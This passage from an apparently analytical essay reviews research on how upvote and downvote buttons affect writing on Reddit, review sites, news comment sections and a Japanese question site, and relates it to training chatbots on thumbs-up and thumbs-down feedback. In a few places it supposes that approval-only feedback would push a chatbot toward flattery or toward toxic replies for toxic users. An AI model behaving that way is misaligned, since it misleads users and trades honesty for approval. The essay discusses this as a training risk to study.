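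Difference-in-differences works best when the change is unrelated to how the community was already developing. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues argue that this holds here because moderators hid buttons that people misused or that didn't suit the subreddit's purpose, and weren't responding to the rhetoric in the comments.

The debates that Yarosh and two colleagues studied make this less convincing. The researchers looked at eight subreddits that had hidden the downvote, four of which later brought it back. Some members complained that people used the downvote to mark disagreement, or voted down every new post. Others worried that it made the community negative, which is close to a complaint about how people write. One reason for restoring the button was that it had been hidden only as a temporary measure, for instance after an influx of new members. In that case, the mix of commenters changes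 at the same time as the buttons.

Some subreddits also looked for other solutions. *Down with Downvotes* mentions clear, prominently displayed rules about when to downvote. Such rules might change behavior by themselves, and a moderator unhappy with a subreddit's tone could easily introduce new rules and hide the button in the same month.

The regression includes rules on trolling, hate speech, civility and evidence-based argument, among others, but it records only whether a rule existed, not how strictly moderators enforced it. According to Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues, some subreddits hid the downvote to create a "safe space" for their members. Moderators with that goal may also have deleted hostile comments more often. The coding scheme puts deleted comments in the category "other", so stricter deletion could lower the demagogic score without anyone writing differently.

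The regression also doesn't include comment length. A longer comment has more room for a fact and a reason, so if people wrote longer comments after the change, the deliberative score could rise without any improvement in how they argued.

Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues call their results mainly observational and ask for experiments to establish whether the buttons cause the differences. That caution seems right. The first comparison, with seven communities and several years of data for most of them, is fair evidence that hiding the downvote did not make these subreddits more demagogic. It is weaker evidence that hiding the downvote made them better, and the evidence on having no votes at all is weaker still.

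### Why the prediction may have failed

Based on reward learning, we would expect divisive writing to spread without downvotes, but on Reddit it declined. If the confounding changes above don't explain the decline, there are at least two other possible explanations.

*Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* (2024), a paper on arguments about guns on Reddit, describes how downvotes can set off a chain of hostile exchanges or discourage people from speaking at all. Without a downvote button, people would have less to resent and retaliate against, and more of those with unpopular views might stay and explain themselves.

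Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues compared whole subreddits and did not follow individual commenters, so their result can't test this explanation or the fifth prediction, that the people who used to receive many downvotes would improve the most.

The other explanation keeps reward learning but changes an assumption about who gets downvoted. In the earlier example, the polarising reply got 50 downvotes per 1,000 readers and the measured one only 5, which may be realistic for a mixed audience. But readers of r/Conservative, r/atheism and r/EnoughTrumpSpam largely agree with each other, so if they downvote to mark disagreement, the downvotes will mostly go to dissenting comments.

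Suppose nearly all members of a subreddit oppose the cuts to route 9. A careful comment in favor of the cuts gets 20 upvotes and 25 downvotes per 1,000 readers, while an attack on the downtown elite gets 60 and 10. If a comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, divided by the number of readers, the two comments score −0.005 and 0.050, a gap of 0.055. With upvotes only, they score 0.020 and 0.060, and the gap shrinks to 0.040. In general, ignoring downvotes raises a comment's score by the share of readers who downvoted it, so the most heavily downvoted comments gain the most. Here, the careful comment gains 0.025, compared with 0.010 for the attack.

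The attack still wins in both cases, so this can explain why hiding the downvote might reduce demagogic writing, but not why also hiding the upvote would increase it. If upvotes favor attacks, hiding them should reduce demagogic writing. Either upvotes in these subreddits mostly rewarded good arguments, or the increase came from the politics of 2016 and after.

If resentment explains the Reddit result, the improvement will not carry over to chatbots, because a model in training doesn't resent a thumbs-down. If a penalty on dissent explains it, the effect can carry over, because that penalty works through the reward alone. Users who press thumbs-down when a chatbot contradicts them would teach it to avoid careful disagreement, just as members of a like-minded subreddit might teach a commenter. Removing the thumbs-down button would then reduce the pressure to agree, although thumbs-up feedback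 alone would still favor flattery.

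## Other forums that removed or added a vote button

On Reddit, moderators only hid the buttons, and they chose when to do it. On three other sites (a discussion forum, a restaurant review site and a site for everyday questions), the company itself changed the buttons for everyone. These sites are less political too, so they can show whether writing also stays as good without downvotes when people aren't arguing about politics.

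### Sites that removed the downvote

*Haters Gonna Hate?* (Khern-am-nuai, Yoo and colleagues, 2020) studied an online discussion forum that removed its downvote option. Afterwards, people wrote more posts and replies. The average sentiment of the replies did not change significantly, so people don't seem to have replaced downvotes with nasty replies.

The replies also seemed to contain more information. Words for product attributes became more frequent, and the replies to each post covered a wider range of topics. The measure of range was the Gini coefficient, which here captures how unevenly the replies are spread across topics. It is 0 when every topic takes up an equal share of the text, and 0.45 when four topics take up 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The average coefficient fell after the forum removed the downvote.

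If threads got longer, that may explain part of this, because a thread with twenty replies can cover more topics than a thread with two, even if no single reply is more informative. A growing forum also gains posts and replies regardless of its vote buttons. Average sentiment is a weak check on toxicity, because friendlier replies from other people can offset a few vicious ones.

Yu, Yin and Khern-am-nuai (2026) found in *Fewer Reviews but Better Content* that people wrote fewer but better reviews after a restaurant review platform disabled downvotes.

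Their method was regression discontinuity in time, which suits changes that reach every user at once and so leave nobody to compare with. Researchers fit one trend to the period before the change and another to the period after, and treat the jump between the two as the effect. A simple version for weekly data is

reviews in week t = a + b·t + c·after + d·t·after + noise.

Here t counts weeks from the change, and "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The old trend is b, the jump is c, and any change in the trend is d. Suppose a site gets 970, 980 and 990 reviews in the last three weeks with downvotes and 900, 910 and 920 in the first three weeks without them. If the old trend had continued, the site would have had 1,000 reviews in the first week after the change. It had 900, so the jump is −100. Comparing the two averages, 980 and 910, would give −70 and understate the loss.

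The jump also includes the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. If the platform redesigned its review page on the day it disabled downvotes, the method can't separate the two effects. Because there are only a limited number of days close to the change, researchers have to include more distant ones, and the result then depends on choosing the right shape for the trend. If reviewers adapt slowly over several months, their adaptation becomes part of the trend and is hard to distinguish from other changes during that period.

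A rise in average quality with a fall in quantity also looks like a composition effect. Suppose 60 reviewers write reviews of quality 7 and 40 write reviews of quality 4, for an average of 5.8. If half of the weaker group stops writing, the average rises to 6.25 although nobody has improved. Yu and colleagues instead suggest an author effect, in which the reviewers who stayed wrote better because they wanted to stand out. Two of their findings make this plausible. Quantity fell more among long-standing reviewers, who seem unlikely to write the worst reviews. Quality rose mostly among reviewers with few followers, who have the most to gain from being noticed.

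They suggest that a sense of unfairness caused the drop in quantity. This complicates the resentment theory, which assumes that people resent the downvote. Perhaps experienced reviewers had relied on downvotes to push bad reviews down the page and felt cheated when bad and good reviews looked more alike.

Reviewers' wish to stand out could be a third reason why writing improves without downvotes, besides less resentment and a smaller penalty for dissent. This reason depends on reviews competing for readers' attention. A chatbot's reply reaches the user who asked for it anyway, so the reason may not apply to a language model.

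Whether people post more or less seems to depend on the site, since the discussion forum gained replies and the restaurant platform lost reviews. Reddit is closer to the restaurant platform, but the size of its loss is unclear. The draft *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting* reported 24% fewer comments after 21 subreddits hid the button, but its second analysis, which compares 209 subreddits that hid the button with 308 that didn't, found a difference of only 2%. This gap suggests that differences between subreddits, or changes over time, matter more than the button. The number of comments has no equivalent for a chatbot, because it answers every prompt. A change in quantity matters here mainly because it may mean that the mix of writers has changed.

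### A randomized trial on r/politics

Randomization would remove most of these doubts. J. Nathan Matias and colleagues ran the r/politics trial mentioned earlier, in which they hid the downvote button some of the time. Matias had developed software for such experiments during his doctorate. The software, described in Citizens and Technology Lab's *CivilServant* (2025), can randomly assign accounts or events to groups, make a change for one group and record what follows.

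Removing downvote buttons on Reddit's r/politics "did not offer substantial benefits", according to the title of a Tildes discussion of the trial, *A pilot study conducted on r/politics on Reddit*. One commenter there said the researchers wrote that they had too little data to draw reliable conclusions about anything.

This could happen if the change reached less than 40% of voters, as estimated earlier. If the effect on the discussion is proportional to the share of voters who lose the button, the trial would have produced less than 40% of the full effect. The data needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, and (1/0.4)² = 6.25, so the trial would have needed more than six times as much data as one that reached every voter.

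A style sheet also applies to a whole subreddit at once, so researchers can only randomize periods, such as days. A day with thousands of comments then counts as little more than one observation.

Another commenter objected that culture changes slowly and that hiding the button now and then would not change it. This is a good objection if the benefit comes from people gradually becoming less defensive, because a trial that keeps switching the button on and off can only measure quick reactions. Even a much larger trial of this kind would miss a slow improvement. The result is therefore evidence against a large, immediate benefit of hiding the button on r/politics, but hardly any evidence against a small or gradual one.

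### A Japanese site that added an approval button

Goto and Tsuru (2025), in *Social Approval Seeking and Misperceived Legitimization*, studied a large Japanese question-and-answer site that started with no vote buttons, unlike the forums in the studies above, which started with both. On June 26, 2018, without warning, the site introduced something close to an upvote by giving every user 39 tokens a week to award to questions and answers they valued. Each post publicly displayed the number of tokens it had received. There was no token for disapproval, although users could report a post to the staff.

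On September 20 the site also let users exchange the tokens they had received for shopping coupons, at about 6.8 yen per token. The most successful post between 2017 and 2019 received 345 tokens, worth only about 2,300 yen. Here too, most posts got no feedback, with 62% receiving no tokens while their threads were open.

Goto and Tsuru measured toxicity by comparing answers with ones that moderators had deleted for breaking the site's rules on conduct. A program called FastText learned a list of numbers for each word, called a vector, such that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. The vector of an answer is the average over its words, and the toxicity score is the cosine similarity between this vector and the average vector of the deleted answers:

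toxicity of answer p = cos( vector of p, average vector of deleted answers ).

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. It can detect new slang that a fixed list of insults would miss, but averaging discards word order, so "He called you an idiot, and he was wrong" would score much like an insult.

Everyone got the tokens at the same time, so Goto and Tsuru compared users who had public social media profiles with users who had private profiles or none, assuming that the first group cared more about approval. The toxicity of the first group's answers rose relative to the second group's by about 0.22 standard deviations after the tokens arrived, and by about 0.49 after the coupons arrived. If toxicity scores follow a bell curve, these increases would move an average answer from the 50th percentile to the 59th and 69th, respectively.

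The questions could have become more provocative, so Goto and Tsuru used only questions that users had posted before the change and could still answer afterwards. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the change, and the mix of users stayed stable, so this is an effect on authors. The increase appeared only among people who actively posted on social media, not among those with an idle public profile. This supports the idea that the profiles indicate a wish for approval.

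The design has two limits that matter for comparison with Reddit. The site closes each question after 15 days, so the main estimates cover only about the first two weeks of each change, when the feature was new. The method also measures only the difference between the two groups, so it would give the same result if tokens made everyone a little more polite but approval-seekers' politeness rose less than that of the rest.

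#### Misperceived legitimization

People whose answers became more toxic gained likes from other toxic users but lost more from everyone else, so they received fewer likes overall. Under reward learning, we would expect them to stop writing toxic answers.

Goto and Tsuru explain this with "misperceived legitimization". Some people with hostile views hold back because they expect others to object. When they see a hostile answer with many likes on the site's top page, they conclude that the community approves and start to write the same way, even though the likes came from a vocal minority. As this explanation would suggest, the largest increases were among people who had never had a post deleted but whose language resembled that of known rule-breakers.

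They also tested the explanation by comparing periods when the top page had no toxic posts, toxic posts without likes, and toxic posts with likes. Toxicity rose significantly only when the toxic posts had likes. People apparently reacted to the approval a toxic post had received, not just to seeing it. But this test is weaker than the rest of the design because the posts on the top page were not random. A heated news story might put a popular hostile answer there and also make people angry.

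The result matches the second prediction above, that upvote-only schemes favor divisive writing, but for a different reason. The prediction assumed that divisive writing gets more upvotes, and here toxic writing got fewer. The actual reason depends on people watching what happens to others and misjudging it.

A model trained on the same tokens would probably move in the opposite direction. Its reward would be the tokens that toxic answers actually receive, which are fewer, and it doesn't see a top page or guess what the community thinks. But toxic users did give toxic answers more likes, so a chatbot that can recognize such a user from the conversation would still be rewarded for giving them toxic answers.

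### Hidden scores on programming subreddits

Reddit also lets moderators hide the scores of new comments for a minute to a day. Users can still vote up or down, and votes still affect the order of comments and the author's karma. Tausczik and Cupani (2020), in *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*, used this setting to study what people do when they can't immediately see how others have voted.

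Of 226 subreddits about software development and data science, 34 hid scores. These averaged about 565,000 subscribers, against 66,000 for the rest, and had twice as many moderators. Tausczik and Cupani therefore used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each subreddit was to hide scores, given its topic, popularity, age and moderation, and paired each of the 34 with a similarly likely one that showed them.

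| Outcome | Scores visible | Scores hidden | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts with at least one reply | 71% | 80% | 0.31 |
| Poor replies per post | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Replies with links per post | 0.92 | 1.07 | 0.13 |
| Blocks of code per post | 0.24 | 0.14 | −0.21 |

The four effect sizes, given in standard deviations, are all small. Words that signal agreement or disagreement were about equally common in both groups. Tausczik and Cupani conclude that visible scores discourage people from joining a discussion but reward those who make an effort, since writing code takes more work than pasting a link.

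The finding on code is the most useful one for the present question. The finding on links would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for running 13 tests. The finding on poor replies may reflect changes in how people voted rather than how they wrote, because a reply counted as poor if moderators deleted it or if its score was zero or lower. In an earlier experiment that Tausczik and Cupani describe, Muchnik and colleagues artificially lowered the scores of some comments, and other users upvoted them back to about where they would have been. If nobody can see that a comment has a low score, nobody will upvote it to correct the score, so more replies might end up at zero even if people write exactly as before.

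Hiding scores is also a small change. Half of the subreddits that hid them did so for an hour or less, and readers could still sort the comments by score and infer which ones had higher scores. But people post 48% of comments within an hour of the original post, so hiding scores for an hour can cover much of a discussion.

### Where the results agree and clash

The table puts these studies next to the Reddit comparison from the previous section.

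| Study | Change | Design | Result | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues | Both votes to upvotes only | Difference-in-differences, 7 subreddits | Less demagogic, more deliberative | Few communities, button only hidden |
| Khern-am-nuai and colleagues | Discussion forum removes downvotes | Before and after | More posts and replies, same sentiment, more topics | Growth of the forum, longer threads |
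| Yu and colleagues | Review site removes downvotes | Regression discontinuity in time | Fewer but better reviews | Other changes at the same time |
| *Effects of Hiding Downvote Button on Commenting* | Subreddits hide downvotes | Before and after, 21 subreddits | 24% fewer comments, same overall sentiment | No comparison group |
| Trial on r/politics | Downvotes hidden some of the time | Randomized | No substantial benefit | Too little data, under 40% of voters reached |
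| Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues | Upvotes only to none | Difference-in-differences, 3 to 6 subreddits | More demagogic, less deliberative | Later period includes the 2016 election |
| Goto and Tsuru | None to approval only | Difference-in-differences between users | Toxicity up 0.22 among approval-seekers | Misses effects shared by all users |
| Goto and Tsuru | Approval becomes worth money | Same | Toxicity up 0.49 among approval-seekers | Same |
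| Tausczik and Cupani | Both votes, scores hidden at first | Matched subreddits | More replies, less code | Moderators chose the setting |

None of the studies of sites that removed the downvote found that people wrote worse afterwards, and three found some improvement in argument or information. This is evidence against the prediction that divisive writing spreads without downvotes, although only the 2023 Reddit study measured anything close to divisiveness. A comment such as "They've cut the night bus and I can't get home" has negative sentiment but isn't divisive. The evidence that removing downvotes does no great harm is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps, especially since the only randomized trial found no clear benefit.

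The results from Reddit and the Japanese site conflict on whether approval votes alone are better than no votes. On Reddit, political writing was more demagogic after subreddits removed upvotes as well as downvotes. On the Japanese site, adding an approval button made some people more toxic. The Reddit result is weaker because it may largely reflect the politics of 2016 and after, whereas Goto and Tsuru, who studied the Japanese site, could compare answers to the same questions within weeks.

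But both results can be true, because Goto and Tsuru's method compares users who seek approval with those who don't, while the Reddit study measured only the average. Suppose 30% of a site's users seek approval and become 0.22 standard deviations more toxic relative to the others. This raises the site's average by 0.066. If approval also makes everybody 0.1 less toxic, for instance because people like being thanked, the average still falls by 0.034. Goto and Tsuru's method can't detect this shared change.

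Visible approval may encourage people to put more effort into comments, but it may also make some of them more hostile. Programmers posted about 40% less code when they could not see scores at first, which fits the Reddit finding that writing without votes is less deliberative. The evidence that approval alone is better than no votes is moderately good for effort but poor for civility, so it does not justify ranking approval alone higher for discourse in general.

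## What a vote does to its recipient's next comment

Most of the studies above compare a site before and after a change, so they rarely show whether the same people changed how they wrote or different people were writing. Studies that follow individual authors from one comment to the next are closer to model training, where feedback on some replies changes the same model's later replies. In two of these studies, people posted more after downvotes, but their writing got worse in one and calmer in the other.

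### Matched authors on four news sites

*How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec, 2014) studied about 42 million comments and 140 million votes from March 2012 to August 2013. They came from the comment sections of CNN, the political news site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and Allkpop, which covers Korean entertainment. The study tested whether operant conditioning, the theory that people repeat what is rewarded and stop doing what is punished, applies to votes. If it does, downvoted authors should write better comments or fewer of them.

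The study measured feedback by the share of votes that were upvotes. When 66 paid workers rated how they would feel about various vote counts, this share explained 92% of the variation in their ratings. Upvotes minus downvotes explained 88%, and the number of upvotes alone explained 41%.

The study counted a comment with at least ten votes as positively evaluated if its share of upvotes was in the top quarter for the site, and as negatively evaluated if it was in the bottom quarter. About a tenth of comments had that many votes. The cutoff for the bottom quarter was 73% upvotes on CNN and 96% on Breitbart, so a Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote counted as negative. "Downvoted" authors in this study are therefore people whose comment did worse than usual for the site, and many of them got far more upvotes than downvotes.

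Better comments get more upvotes, so simply comparing upvoted and downvoted authors would make it hard to separate the effect of votes from the quality of the comments. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its text alone. They then paired authors whose comments had nearly the same predicted share but had received very different votes, one doing well and the other badly. They also matched the authors on comment length, number of earlier comments and past votes. This gave 35,640 pairs on CNN.

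| Average on CNN | Upvoted, before matching | Downvoted, before matching | Upvoted, matched | Downvoted, matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted share of upvotes | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| Words in the comment | 42.1 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Earlier comments | 507 | 735 | 596 | 607 |
| Share of upvotes on earlier comments | 0.833 | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.668 |

The matched upvoted authors usually got about 67% upvotes (bottom row), well below the typical upvoted author, so the results on approval mostly show how less popular commenters respond to one well-received comment.

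Cheng and colleagues compared each author's next three comments with the one that had received the votes. They again used the share of upvotes predicted from a comment's text, because readers seemed to judge downvoted authors more harshly whatever they wrote. On CNN, a downvoted author's later comments in the same thread got a share of upvotes 48 percentage points lower than their text predicted.

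The text itself also got worse after a negative evaluation on all four sites. The decline was small, with an average effect size just under 0.2 on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). There was no consistent change after a positive evaluation.

Downvoted authors posted 30% more often than before, upvoted authors 20% more often, and authors who received no feedback 15% less often. The paper's abstract says that approval doesn't encourage people to write more, which is hard to reconcile with the 20% increase. Authors without feedback were also the most likely to leave the site, and downvoted authors the least likely. In the week after their comments were received badly, people gave more downvotes to others.

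### Did the votes cause the decline?

The matching only works if the two comments in a pair were equally good, and the text model is a weak measure of quality. Its predictions correlated at 0.22 with the actual shares, explaining about 5% of the variation, though they explained 25% of the variation in human judgements of 171 comments.

A model that looks at pairs of neighboring words can easily miss a politely worded sneer. Suppose someone writes one, gets downvotes, and then posts open insults that the model does recognize. The predicted quality of their comments falls, even if they never looked at the votes. Cheng and colleagues reply that the decline was about as large in other threads as in the same one, and that different people voted each time. That makes a quarrel within one thread an unlikely explanation, but a bad evening or a week of upsetting news can affect an author's comments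 in several threads.

Matching may also have selected comments that were better than their downvoted authors usually wrote. The average predicted share for downvoted comments was 0.810 before matching and 0.828 afterwards. If these authors then returned to their usual level, their next comments would look like a decline. The pairs had similar past votes, but Cheng and colleagues didn't match them on the text quality of earlier comments. By the same reasoning, though, the upvoted authors should have improved, but they didn't consistently do so, which makes a return to normal unlikely to be the whole explanation.

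Votes are also rarely the only feedback a comment receives. *Understanding Online Discussion Across Difference* notes that earlier research found downvoted content draws more negative responses than upvoted content. An author who becomes ruder after being downvoted may therefore be reacting to insulting replies rather than to the votes.

An experimenter could settle much of this by adding votes at random and tracking what the commenters write next. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* shows that random voting is feasible on Reddit. One random downvote significantly lowered a comment's later score, while one random upvote had no significant effect. The experiment did not track the commenters' later writing, but it does give the matching method some support, because it shows that a low score is partly due to chance.

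Taken together, the 2014 results are good evidence that worse comments follow downvoted ones, but much weaker evidence that the downvotes are to blame.

### Karma just below a round number

In *The Effect of Downvotes on Content Creation* (2026), Deolankar, Fong and Sriram compared people who had lost the same number of points. According to Dolan's *What happens when people get downvoted on Reddit?* (2026), the researchers followed 17,525 Reddit users daily for 61 days, collected nearly two million comments from more than 32,000 subreddits, and recorded how each comment's score changed over two weeks.

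The method relies on left-digit bias, the tendency to pay most attention to the first digit of a number. Suppose one user's karma falls from 101 to 99 and another's falls from 102 to 100. Both lose two points, but the user who falls to 99 is more likely to notice because the first digit changes. Simply comparing users who were downvoted with users who weren't would be misleading, because people who post provocative opinions attract more downvotes and may also post more in general. But provocative people should be about as likely to have 101 points as 102, and hostile replies should be about equally common in both groups. So if users who fall to 99 then post more than users who fall to 100, the likely cause is that they noticed the loss.

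This comparison measures how the effect of a noticeable loss differs from that of a less noticeable one. It probably understates the full effect of downvotes, since someone who falls to 100 may notice the loss too.

Users may also care about having 100 karma because moderators who require a minimum probably choose a round number. A user who drops to 99 might therefore post more to regain access, even if the disapproval itself doesn't bother them.

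Users posted more after a noticeable loss of karma, until it had recovered. They kept commenting in the subreddits where readers had downvoted them and also tried new ones. Fong thinks they were repairing their reputation.

For tone, the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* used a different comparison. It measured the intensity of a comment's language on each topic with a tool from Google, and compared comments whose scores fell from positive to negative with other comments by the same user that lost points but stayed on the same side of zero. For example, a furious comment about the bus cuts might go from 3 to −2, while the same user's comment about parking goes from 9 to 4. Both lose five points, but only the first changes sign.

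After an intense comment's score changed sign, the commenter wrote less intensely the next time they mentioned the topic. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026), limits this effect to people whose views were already extreme. The researchers found no evidence that upvotes moderate tone in the same way. The abstract gives no effect sizes, so the change may be too small for a reader to notice.

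The evidence on tone is also weaker than the evidence on posting. Whether someone has 101 or 102 points is close to chance, but comments that fall below zero are probably more extreme than comments that don't. People tend to follow an unusually intense remark with a milder one regardless of votes, and the comparison corrects for this only if the two sets of comments started out equally intense. It also leaves out everyone who never mentioned the topic again, and dropping a topic is an obvious response to downvotes.

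### Worse or calmer?

Both studies found that people post more after downvotes, and two papers on review platforms report that negative feedback keeps people more involved than no feedback does. Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu (2023), in *Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation*, found that reviewers who received negative feedback were more likely to stay on a restaurant review site than those who received none. *Any feedback is welcome* reports that reviews were both more frequent and better after negative feedback than after no feedback. The two papers' abstracts are so similar that they may describe the same platform, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

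The studies disagree about quality partly because they measured different things. Deolankar and colleagues measured how intense the language was. Cheng and colleagues measured how closely the wording resembled comments that the site's readers upvote, which on a political site may be heated. Suppose someone writes, "This council is a disgrace and every one of them should resign," and after some downvotes writes, "I don't like the cuts." The second comment is calmer, but readers may find it less interesting and upvote it less. The change would then count as an improvement on Deolankar's measure and a decline on Cheng's.

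The studies also used different comparison groups. The 2014 study tested whether people write worse after a bad reception than after a good one. *Any feedback is welcome* compared a bad reception with silence and found that people write better after the bad reception. An author could easily write worse after a bad reception than after a good one and still write better than after silence.

The sites also differ. Reddit adds up votes into karma, which other users can see and which authors can try to regain after losing it. Cheng and colleagues describe no such running total on the news sites. Fong expects the Reddit results to hold where users have some kind of reputation, so they may not hold on the news sites. A commenter in *Research about online communities with upvotes and downvotes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that downvoted comments stay just as visible as others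 on some sites. A downvote there doesn't reduce the number of people who see the comment, so it may feel like merely an insult.

Subject matter may play a part too. Two of the 2014 sites covered news and politics, while the Reddit sample included tens of thousands of subreddits on a wide range of subjects. The University of Michigan's account leaves open whether the moderating effect extends to politics or religion. The 2014 study also stopped after three comments. An angry person can write that many in ten minutes, but repairing a reputation takes longer.

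These differences are large enough that both results could be right. If one is wrong, it is probably the 2014 finding that quality declined, because the decline is small and its measurement depends on a text model that misses most of what voters respond to.

### Approval as reinforcement

If approval works as a reward, people should write more of what their readers like. The Twitter finding on outrage, described earlier, fits this. In two preregistered experiments on 240 people, Brady and colleagues also found that positive feedback for outraged posts made people more likely to express outrage later. The experiments help because on Twitter an upsetting event can increase both outrage and the number of likes it receives.

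What readers upvote varies between threads, however. *Social Norms and the Dynamics of Online Incivility* (Shmargad, Coe and colleagues, 2021) analyzed more than 6,000 comments on newspaper articles. People who had written something uncivil were more likely to do so again if it had received upvotes, and also if nearby comments were uncivil. Repeated incivility received more upvotes when the comments around it were uncivil too. The study is observational, so the pattern could instead come from habitually rude people seeking out threads where rudeness is popular.

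The 2014 study provides some evidence against the idea that approval leads people to write more of what readers like. It measured quality by using a comment's text to predict the share of upvotes it would get on that site. If authors learned from approval, their next comments should have scored higher, but scores did not consistently rise. However, the effect on Twitter was only 2–3%, and a text model that explains 5% of the variation in votes could easily fail to detect a change of that size, particularly over three comments.

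A field experiment led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development provides evidence on how much people comment. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) randomly assigned 520 Americans to six private subreddits to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. They paid people in two subreddits $2 for each day they commented, reminded people in another two to be civil, and did neither in the last two. Participants wrote 5,819 comments.

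People whose earlier comments had a higher average score wrote more the next day. The amount they wrote jumped at a score of 1, where every Reddit comment starts, so it seemed to matter whether upvotes outnumbered downvotes. People were randomly assigned to subreddits, but their votes came from other participants. An average over all earlier comments also changes slowly, so it mostly measures how popular someone is in the group. Popular people may write more because they feel at home there, or they may be popular because they are keen and write well. The result may therefore not contradict the finding that downvotes make people post more, although it appears to.

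The experiment provides little evidence about whether votes change style, because toxicity was very low throughout, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most participants were liberals who largely agreed with each other.

### Likes with and without dislikes

Unlike these studies, *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) compares people who can receive only approval with people who can receive both approval and disapproval, first in a simulation and then in an experiment.

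In the simulation, an author can post any of five positions on an issue, from strongly against to strongly in favor. Readers tend to like positions close to their own and dislike distant ones. The author keeps a value for each position and updates it after posting there:

new value = (1 − b) · old value + b · (likes − dislikes) / 2.

Here b sets how quickly new feedback replaces old, and the formula omits dislikes when readers can only like posts. The author chooses positions with higher values more often. With 50 readers spread evenly over the five positions, the model's formulas give a moderate post about 18 likes on average and an extreme one about 14. When readers can also dislike posts, the moderate post still has an average net score of about 15, but the extreme post's falls to just above zero. The gap grows from about 4 to about 15, so the author learns to be moderate faster. Extreme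 posts started at 40% of the total and fell after 20 rounds to 29% with likes only and 10% with both buttons.

In the experiment, 600 people chose repeatedly among five options for a cash bonus, with green points for likes and red points for dislikes. They made extreme choices 27% of the time when there were only green points and 13% of the time when there were both. Participants didn't write anything or express opinions, so the experiment doesn't measure how it feels when real people reject a comment. That is an advantage for the comparison with chatbots, because a model in training also receives only a number. The result supports the prediction that approval-only feedback favors divisive writing.

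Konovalova and colleagues found that dislikes moderate opinion less when readers are reluctant to give them. In the simulation, an extreme post gets almost as many dislikes as likes, but reluctance may be common among real readers, since upvotes made up 82% to 95% of all votes on the four news sites. The simulation also assumed an audience spread evenly over all opinions. In a like-minded subreddit, dislikes would go mostly to dissenters, such as the writer of the careful comment in favor of the bus cuts in the earlier example.

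In another of their experiments, 98 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to post a similar statement after receiving various combinations of likes and dislikes. Each step up in likes, on a six-step scale, raised the rating by 6.0 points, and each step up in dislikes lowered it by 5.3. In the notation used earlier, w is about 0.9, with no sign that dislikes count double. The situations were imaginary, though, and real dislikes would probably upset people more.

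### When disapproval corrects and when it provokes

In this model, the benefit of dislikes depends on people wanting to avoid them. Konovalova and colleagues also simulated two opposing groups whose members hear mostly from their own side. After 50 rounds, 38% of posts were extreme with likes only and 19% with both buttons. But when people who wrote extreme posts enjoyed dislikes, as proof that they had annoyed the other side, the share rose to 54%.

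The other studies suggest that disapproval is more likely to correct people who have a reputation to recover and whose comment was more extreme than they need it to be. The source of the disapproval may also matter. Cheng and colleagues suggested that commenters might respond better to a site's administrators than to fellow users, and later evidence on moderators is consistent with this. Alsup's *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (2026) describes a University of Florida study of Reddit in which users broke fewer rules and posted better content after moderators removed a post. Moderators usually remove a post for breaking a rule, while a downvote may only mean that someone disagrees.

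Downvoted commenters on the news sites went on to downvote others, which is the clearest sign that downvotes provoke people. This supports the resentment theory, at least for some people. A chatbot can't retaliate like this, and ordinary training doesn't reward it for getting a thumbs-down. Disapproval in training should therefore work more like the red points in the experiment than like a downvote on Breitbart, as long as users press thumbs-down for bad replies and not for unwelcome ones.

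The response to silence may also help explain why demagogic writing fell on Reddit when moderators hid the downvote, since people who would have been downvoted got silence instead. Suppose a subreddit has 100 comments a day and 20 of them are demagogic. If the people who write those 20 respond as people did on the news sites, they will write 26 after downvotes (30% more) but 17 after silence (15% fewer). If the other 80 comments stay the same, the demagogic share is about 25% with downvotes and 18% without them, even though nobody has changed how they write. The 15% figure comes from ignored comments in general, and demagogic writers may be harder to discourage. But if this is what happened, the improvement on Reddit came from demagogic writers commenting less, and a developer who removes the thumbs-down button shouldn't expect the same from a chatbot.

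## Training experiments with approval only, disapproval only, or both

When a forum hides a vote button, the people who comment there may change as well. Researchers can rule this out with language models by training identical copies of a model, one on approval only, another on disapproval only and a third on both. In these experiments, models trained on approval alone became more repetitive and wrote shorter replies, while those trained on disapproval alone kept more of their variety and wrote longer replies, though one ended up producing gibberish. The feedback came mostly from automatic checkers and other models rather than people, and the researchers scored accuracy or overall quality rather than tone.

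### Keeping only the approved replies

The simplest way to train without disapproval is to let the model write several replies to each prompt, keep only the approved ones, and train the model to make them more likely. Training maximizes the average log-probability, log π(y | x), of the approved replies. This is the same calculation as supervised training on example answers, except that the model wrote the examples itself. Decugis and colleagues point out that a policy gradient becomes this method when the weight on failures goes to zero.

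Training on approval only can work well. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested a version called RAFT on reasoning problems. It was competitive with PPO and GRPO, two standard methods that also learn from failures.

One side effect of training only on approved answers is that easy prompts make up a disproportionate share of the training data. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) describes this effect for mathematics. Suppose a chatbot writes eight birthday poems and eight answers about tax, and users approve six of the poems and two of the tax answers. The model then trains on three times as many poems as tax answers.

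### KTO and the weight of a thumbs-down

KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is a method for learning from single marks of approval and disapproval, without a separate reward model. It is based on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

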